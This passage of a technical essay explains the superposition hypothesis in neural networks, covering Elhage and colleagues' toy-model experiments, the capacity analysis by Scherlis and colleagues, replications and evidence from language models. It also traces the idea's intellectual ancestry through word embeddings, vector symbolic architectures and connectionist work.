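For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network, identical except that it had no ReLU. In each network, they took two measurements of every feature's direction. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and zero if it does not. The sum of its squared overlaps with the other features' directions is zero if the feature has its own dimension.

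### Twenty features in five dimensions

In the first experiment, 20 features had to fit into five dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the first five carried 83% of the total importance. The linear network represented these five orthogonally and ignored the other 15, however sparse the features were. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active.

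As the features became rarer, the ReLU network represented more of them. The most important features kept their own dimensions at first, while less important ones formed pairs with opposite directions. When features were very rare, all of them shared dimensions with others, and the network used negative biases to remove the interference. A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed essentially the same pattern.

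Opposite directions are as far from orthogonal as possible, so these pairs differ from the almost orthogonal vectors in the hypothesis. But each feature interferes only with its opposite. If 60 features form 30 opposite pairs in 30 dimensions, each feature is opposite to one other and exactly orthogonal to the remaining 58.

Elhage and colleagues found other arrangements when they gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Depending on the sparsity, features formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons, with each group in its own orthogonal subspace. They thought this geometry might be partly a quirk of their model. When they tested features that were not independent, the network tended to give orthogonal directions to features that occurred together and to let features interfere if they never occurred together. *Zoom In* had assumed a similar tendency in its explanation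 of the car circuit.

Doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the number of features the network learned, although the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with dimension. Each additional feature is sometimes active, so more features mean more interference. Sparse recovery theory likewise implies that, at a fixed level of sparsity, the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

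### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, in which two equally important features must share one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. Each feature is active with probability *p*, and when active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

One option is to give them opposite directions, 1 and −1. If the features are 0.8 and 0, then *h* is 0.8, the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns them into 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, then *h* is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, so the total squared error averages 1/3 when both features are active. This happens with probability *p*², so the expected cost is

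*p*²/3.

The other option is to keep one feature and ignore the second. The network reproduces the first feature perfectly, and its best guess for the second is the average value, *p*/2. The expected cost is the variance of the second feature, which is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

*p*/3 − *p*²/4.

Sharing is better when *p*²/3 is less than *p*/3 − *p*²/4, which means when *p* is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

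| *p* | Opposite directions | One feature kept | Opposite directions, no ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.098 | 0.195 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.218 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 | 0.0066 |

When features are rare, ignoring one adds a loss roughly proportional to *p*, the probability that it is active, while sharing adds a loss proportional to *p*². Ignoring a feature therefore adds about nine times as much loss as sharing when features are active 10% of the time, and about 99 times as much when they are active 1% of the time.

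The last column shows why this fails without the ReLU. When the features are 0.8 and 0, the second output stays at −0.8. In general, each output is the correct value minus the other feature's value, plus the bias. The best bias corrects the average error, but each output still has an error with the variance of one feature. The total loss is twice that of keeping one feature, and the same as ignoring both and always guessing the average. Shortening the two directions to about 0.71 reduces the loss to that of keeping one feature, but no linear network can do better.

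Importance also affects the threshold. If the first feature has an importance of 1 and the second has an importance of *v*, which is at most 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4*v*/(2 + 5*v*). A feature a tenth as important as the other is therefore worth including only if *p* is below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues mapped the best arrangement for different values of sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries, which they call phase changes, between ignoring the extra feature, sharing the dimension and giving the extra feature the dimension to itself.

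These calculations compare only a few fixed arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature network without a bias exactly. When both features are common and important, the network may give them nearly the same direction, with weights of about 0.71 each. Both outputs are then the average of the two features, and the loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Keeping only one feature without a bias gives a loss of *p*/3, because the network can then output only zero for the other.

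### Computing with shared neurons

The network described so far only stored features, and its middle layer had no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues next applied a ReLU to the middle layer, which turned its units into neurons. At each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the one with the lowest error. When each feature was active at most 4% of the time, the best network represented each feature with a different pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs. The result resembled Thorpe's code in which units A and B together mean green.

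The extra ReLU in this network was unnecessary, however. When the middle layer had a bias, the network made all the activations positive, so the ReLU had no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore switched to computing the absolute value of every feature, which requires a nonlinear middle layer. The features now ranged from −1 to 1. Two neurons per feature can compute this exactly, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

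*Toy Models of Superposition* also describes networks trained with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 of the features exactly. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the first 20 carried about 99% of the total importance. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron responded to only one feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic, although about nine inputs in ten contained no active features. Between 10% and 0.1%, neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic, while others combined many less important features.

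Some neurons shared features unequally. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If B is −1 and A is absent, the neuron's activation is 0.5. It adds the correct value of 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. If A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. A second neuron cancels this false signal by strongly inhibiting B's output whenever A is positive. The sum for B is then negative, and the final ReLU turns it into zero.

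Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from feature A, while B would appear among the weaker ones. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their SoLU language models. The resemblance is suggestive, but the two features in the toy network are unrelated, while some of the weak activations in language models may have related meanings. The task also treats every feature separately. Testing whether superposition helps with more complicated computations would require tasks in which features interact.

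### Replications

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Spencer Becker-Kahn, reproduced basic results from the paper. They wrote their own code from a description in an early draft, so a bug in the original program is unlikely to explain the findings. Marius Hobbhahn later replicated the first experiments and those with a ReLU in the middle layer, and his findings were identical. But all the replications used the same kind of artificial data, so they do not test whether the assumptions behind that data are realistic.

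Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer replicated several results and looked for ways to prevent polysemantic neurons. They gave toy networks enough neurons that features did not have to share them, and found a way to initialise and train the networks that made the neurons monosemantic. Their results suggest that, at least in some cases, neurons can be monosemantic without making a network perform worse.

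Neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to represent each feature separately. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the initial weights led to this result.

### Dimensions as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a related model that they could solve mathematically. They treat dimensions as a limited budget, called capacity, and define the share of feature *i* as

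*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)².

A feature with a dimension to itself has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1), or ½, and each colour in the triangle has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or ⅔. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

When capacity is divided optimally between two features that share dimensions, a little more capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for either one. Otherwise, the network could reduce its error by moving capacity from one to the other. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would still reduce the error by more than this common amount, and no capacity if even the first bit would reduce it by less.

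Their network has to predict a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs, Σ*v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², with fewer neurons than inputs. Each neuron computes the square of a weighted sum. When the inputs are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of 1, the expected error is

(*k* − 1) Σ(‖*W*ᵢ‖² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σ(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²,

where the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first term measures errors in each feature's own effect. The second measures interference, which makes the network predict interactions between features that do not exist. The kurtosis *k* is high for sparse features, which makes the first term matter more and interference matter relatively less.

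Scherlis and colleagues prove that features share dimensions in this model only if *k* is greater than 3. If a feature is active with probability *p* and then uniformly distributed over a range centred on zero, *k* is 9/(5*p*), so *p* must be below 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 in the two-feature example, although the networks perform different tasks. Sparsity also widens the range of importance over which features share dimensions. At *p* = 0.1, features share if their importance is between 12% and 100% of the level needed for a full dimension. At *p* = 0.01, the range starts at about 1%.

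In both models, important features get their own dimensions, unimportant ones get none, and sparse features of intermediate importance share dimensions. But Scherlis and colleagues' model places all the shared features in one large group, where each may overlap with many others, while the other model places them in pairs and other small groups. If a layer contains only opposite pairs, it can be rotated so that each neuron represents just two features, but no rotation can do this for a large group. How polysemantic the neurons are may therefore depend on the network's architecture as well as on its features.

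### From toy networks to large ones

The experiments prove that ordinary training can produce superposition, which the connectionists' capacity calculations could not show. The researchers also knew every feature in advance, so their interpretation of the results is reliable.

Elhage and colleagues chose conditions that favour superposition. They made the features sparse, mostly independent and more numerous than the dimensions, and they rewarded the network for reconstructing all of them. A language model is instead trained to predict the next token, and nobody knows how common or important its features are. Because the toy networks' use of superposition depends on both, the experiments alone cannot settle whether large models use it. The researchers say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

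*Toy Models of Superposition* argues that its toy model matches what researchers had seen in real networks. For example, InceptionV1 seemed to have more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are presumably rarer than the edges in earlier layers. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 makes this argument less convincing. Its last-layer neurons are mostly easy to interpret, even though the training data was the same and the features were therefore just as rare. Differences in architecture might explain this without ruling out superposition, since Scherlis and colleagues found that architecture affects how features share dimensions.

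The toy experiments also assume that features correspond to directions, an assumption that passed a test in a transformer Wattenberg and colleagues had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear network could read the state of the board from the transformer's activations, but a linear one could not. Olah suggested that the transformer might be using a different set of linear features. Neel Nanda reports in a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition* that the transformer represented each piece as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of black or white, and that a linear method could read the board in those terms. The prediction could easily have failed, so this is good evidence for linear features in that model, though it does not show that the model has more features than dimensions.

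More recent evidence is mixed. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the output matrices of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the matrices' directions were roughly inversely proportional to the models' width, as a toy model predicted. But random directions would follow the same rule, and some overlap is unavoidable because these matrices have a direction for every token in the vocabulary, usually many more than there are dimensions. The result supports superposition among tokens but does not show how many features the hidden layers represent. The predicted link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors, has held up less well. In the 2022 toy networks, superposition more than tripled vulnerability to such inputs, but Bereska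 et al. (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that training networks to resist them can increase the effective number of features. They estimated this number with sparse autoencoders, however, which missed most of the true features in one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

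## What the citations show about the hypothesis's ancestry

Elhage and colleagues have given two accounts of where the superposition hypothesis came from. In the first version of *Toy Models of Superposition*, they wrote that they knew of "two separate origins" of the idea in neural networks. One was the study of polysemantic neurons, which led to the hypothesis in *Zoom In*. The other was Cheung and colleagues' work on storing several models in one set of weights. Elhage and colleagues did not mention Arora and colleagues' paper on word senses or Goh's essay on thought vectors, although both had used the word "superposition" in 2016 for sums of meaningful directions.

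In the revised version of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call Arora and colleagues' paper the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of, and say that Goh extended the idea to other kinds of vectors. Meanwhile, researchers studying individual neurons were finding polysemantic ones. A natural guess was that the activity of other neurons shows which of a neuron's meanings applies, and this guess eventually became the superposition hypothesis. Cheung and colleagues' work is a separate line of research.

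The revised history is more complete, but it is weaker evidence of what influenced the research, because the citations to Arora and Goh were added after publication. The paper thanks Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out related work it had missed, but doesn't specify which work. Which work is earliest also depends on what counts as superposition, since McClelland and Rumelhart described a "superpositional" memory in 1985.

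### Mathematics with a clear source

The influence of compressed sensing, another name for the sparse recovery theory that Goh used, is much easier to trace. About a dozen of the 57 references in the first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* are on this subject. Elhage and colleagues also thank Alex Dimakis and Piotr Indyk, who each co-wrote one of those references, for discussing the results with them.

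One of the borrowed results is a step in a proof. Do Ba, Indyk, Price and Woodruff had shown that recovering *n* features from *m* dimensions, with at most *k* active at once, requires *m* to be at least some constant times *k* log(*n*/*k*). Elhage and colleagues show that a sufficiently accurate toy network could be turned into a recovery method of this kind, provided its directions are suitably spread out, so the same limit applies. If each feature is active with probability *p*, then *k* is about *pn*, and the condition becomes

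*m* ≥ constant × *pn* log(1/*p*).

For a fixed *p*, the maximum number of features is therefore proportional to the number of dimensions, but reducing *p* from 1% to 0.1% multiplies that maximum by about 6.7.

### From word vectors to *Zoom In*

Goh is the most direct personal link between word embeddings and the hypothesis. In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh credited Arora's team with finding sparse structure in word2vec. Goh then co-wrote *Zoom In* and later gave Elhage and colleagues detailed feedback on their paper. Goh could plausibly have brought the idea from word embeddings to this later work.

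The documents don't show that the hypothesis came from Arora's paper or Goh's 2016 essay. Neither is among the 44 references in *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues credit Goh with describing how several neurons work and with discovering the first circuit motif, but that motif is the use of negative weights for specialisation, not superposition. The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* links to another piece by Goh, on features in linear models, but not to the 2016 essay.

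The arguments also differ. Goh relied on sparse recovery, which *Zoom In* does not mention. One might expect a mention if the argument had come from Goh. The general idea may still have come from conversation, which would not appear in a reference list.

Olah and colleagues compared polysemantic neurons with an existing research problem, disentanglement. Researchers in that field try to train networks in which separate units represent separate properties, such as lighting and pose. Elhage and colleagues later pointed out that this work often assumes there are few important properties, whereas superposition is most useful when there are many rare ones.

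Lawrence Chan, whose essay distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, thinks the modern discussion of polysemantic neurons descends from observations made inside trained networks. Chan acknowledges that neuroscientists were discussing such neurons in the 1960s, and Hinton in the early 1980s, but regards most of the earlier discussion as conceptual. The references in *Zoom In* support this view, since they include *Feature Visualization*, which had introduced the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and Nguyen and colleagues' work on neurons with several triggers. This explains where the problem of polysemantic neurons came from, but the proposed solution, superposition, could have had a different source.

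### Neuroscientists in the acknowledgements

Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist known for work on sparse coding, has connections to several of these groups. He co-wrote Cheung and colleagues' paper, and Olah and colleagues thank him, among others, for comments and support. They had informally presented the ideas in *Zoom In* at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. Kanerva listed the same centre as an affiliation in *Computing with High-Dimensional Vectors* (2017). Olshausen and Kanerva both co-wrote Kleyko, Davies and colleagues' (2021) review of vector symbolic architectures, the family of methods that includes Plate's and Kanerva's symbol vectors.

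Olah's team thanks neuroscientists for lessons about weaknesses in their methods, and Brian Wandell in particular for advice about tuning curves and for stressing the importance of families of neurons. They do not say that they learned about sums of symbol vectors from people at Redwood. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah and others published two years later, did not discuss vector symbolic architectures until readers told them about the connection.

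The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* already cited a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field and proposed sparse coding as a way to find features. The revised version explains that this use of sparse coding reverses the usual approach in neuroscience. Neuroscientists often treat neurons as a sparse code for the input, while interpretability researchers look for a sparse code hidden in the neurons' combined activity.

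### Connections that readers supplied

In a list added after publication, Elhage and colleagues describe three connections that readers pointed out to them, but say they do not understand the work well enough to review it in detail. The first is vector symbolic architectures, whose use of nearly orthogonal vectors they consider closely related to superposition. The second is frames, sets of vectors that span a space and may outnumber its dimensions. The third is further research on encoding sparse vectors in fewer dimensions.

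The three directions for red, green and blue form the Mercedes-Benz frame. In frame theory, a point in the plane can be recovered exactly from its readings along these directions by multiplying each direction by its reading, adding the results and taking two thirds of the sum. For pure green, the readings are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the calculation gives (−0.5, 0.87). But the frame alone cannot recover three features from two numbers, so the colour code also needs sparsity and a ReLU.

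The link to vector symbolic architectures is closer, though similar wording can make it look closer than it is. Kleyko and colleagues call "computing in superposition" the distinguishing feature of these methods. In Plate's work, for example, convolving a role vector with a sum of symbols binds the role to every symbol in one operation. Elhage and colleagues also describe networks that compute in superposition, but their networks apply a nonlinear function to each feature separately, using fewer neurons than the exact calculation would need.

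Olah and colleagues introduced the word "superposition" without giving a source. They may not have taken it from connectionists, because mathematicians and physicists have long used it for sums of vectors or waves. Later citations can make the history look more unified than it was. For example, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) cites Smolensky, Arora's team and Elhage's team. This shows that researchers now see a connection, but not that one existed when the earlier work was written.

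### Composition and superposition

The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* drew on older research on distributed codes. Elhage and colleagues used Thorpe's coloured shapes to distinguish two meanings of "distributed": representing independent features separately, and representing more items than there are neurons.

They cited an encyclopedia entry by Plate, but only on the binding problem. They said their work does not address this problem because it treats a red triangle beside a blue square as just four features that occur together. So they knew of at least one publication by Plate but did not connect their hypothesis with Plate's sums of vectors until later.

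In the 2023 note, Olah calls the separate representation of independent features composition and argues that it competes with superposition for the same capacity. A layer of *m* on-off units has 2ᵐ possible patterns. A set of *n* features that can occur in any combination needs 2ⁿ patterns, so at most *m* such features will fit. Items that never occur together need only one pattern each, so their number can grow exponentially with *m*.

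The same counting applies between these extremes. Ten on-off units have 1,024 patterns. If one pattern means that no feature is present, the limits are:

| Features that may be present at once | Most features that ten units can represent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| up to 2 | 44 |
| up to 3 | 18 |
| up to 5 | 11 |
| any number | 10 |

Most of the gain disappears once two features can occur together. The limits are also generous because they ignore whether later layers could decode the representation. For large numbers, the bits needed to record which *K* of *N* features are present grow roughly as *K* log(*N*/*K*), which also appears in the condition for sparse recovery. Olah describes the argument as an informal, simplified restatement of a key result in compressed sensing.

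Connectionists often credited distributed representations with both generalising well and representing many items efficiently. Olah argues that these benefits trade off against each other, because the first comes from composition and the second from superposition. A network can apply what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas because the two share features. Random patterns for unrelated symbols use units efficiently but don't help the network generalise in this way.

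Olah thought it very possible that someone in neuroscience or connectionism had already noticed the distinction between composition and superposition, and asked readers for references. No exact predecessor seems to have been found, though perhaps only because nobody has searched thoroughly. Van Gelder came close in *Distributed Representation* by separating superposition from looser meanings of "distributed", but the paper's definition covers any items that share resources. By that definition, a red circle and a red square are partly superposed in Thorpe's eight-unit code because they share the unit for red, whereas Olah would call this composition.

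Olah's distinction also helps answer the LibreTexts chapter's objection that symbolic models use superposition too. In Olah's terms, using a "has four legs" feature for both dogs and cats is composition. It becomes superposition only if there are more features than places to store them.

The quantitative part of Olah's argument has a clear precedent. Rosenfeld and Touretzky's 1988 formulas implied that a memory that must hold more symbols at once has to draw them from a far smaller set. Rosenfeld and Touretzky did not present this as a competition between two meanings of "distributed", and neither Olah nor Elhage and colleagues cite them.

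### Seven uses of the word

The table compares seven bodies of work that used the term "superposition" or a close variant.

| Work | What is superposed | Where | Chosen or learned | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985 | traces of experiences | weights | learned | conflicts between similar patterns |
| Plate, 1995, and Frady and colleagues, 2017 | symbol vectors | activations | mostly chosen at random | noise from other symbols in the sum |
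| Arora and colleagues, 2016 | senses of a word | word vectors | learned | rare senses contribute little |
| Goh, 2016 | tags for a picture or caption | activations | learned | number of tags present at once |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2019 | whole models | weights | models learned, keys chosen | noise from other models |
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | car and dog features | activations | learned | features that occur together |
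| Elhage and colleagues, 2022 | more features than dimensions | activations | directions learned, features chosen | number of features present at once |

Word vectors belong to both categories of location, because the network stores them as weights and uses them as activations when it reads a word.

Several of the limits are similar even where there is no sign of contact between the groups. Adding vectors that are not quite orthogonal causes interference whether they represent symbols, features or models, so similar limits are weak evidence that one group learned from another.

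### Selective units in two kinds of network

There seems to be a more specific parallel with Bowers and colleagues' argument that networks learn selective units because they need to keep several things active at once. In Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks, neurons also responded to single features when features were common and to many when features were rare.

Elhage and colleagues do not cite Bowers and colleagues, who had built their argument eight years earlier around how often features occur together. Elhage's group describes its own emphasis on this as a notable difference from the neuroscience literature they had encountered, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

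The numbers agree only in part. With the 300-word vocabulary, the shortest lists that produced letter-selective units in the original experiment had three words, which contain about 27% of the letters. This is close to the 30% at which every toy neuron still responded to only one feature. But most toy neurons were also selective at 10%, the share of letters in a single word, while Bowers and colleagues found no letter-selective units for single words. Martin's repeat of the experiment found none at any list length.

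Selective units also arose for different reasons in the two networks. The toy network had too few neurons for its features. When features were common, sharing neurons caused too much error, so the network did better by computing the most important features well and neglecting the rest. The list network had enough units. A weighted sum can recover each of 30 letters from 200 units even if no unit is selective, as long as no letter's pattern is a weighted sum of the others. This helps explain how Martin's networks could do the task without selective units.

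The need to represent many things at once does not by itself favour individual units either. In the toy networks that only stored features, common features got orthogonal directions, but these did not have to line up with the units. They lined up in the absolute-value networks because the task required the units to compute a nonlinear function of each feature.

A closer test would use a list network with fewer middle units than letters and compare short lists with long ones. If the toy networks' explanation applies, letters should share units when the lists are short. With long lists, the network should give some letters their own units and fail to represent others.
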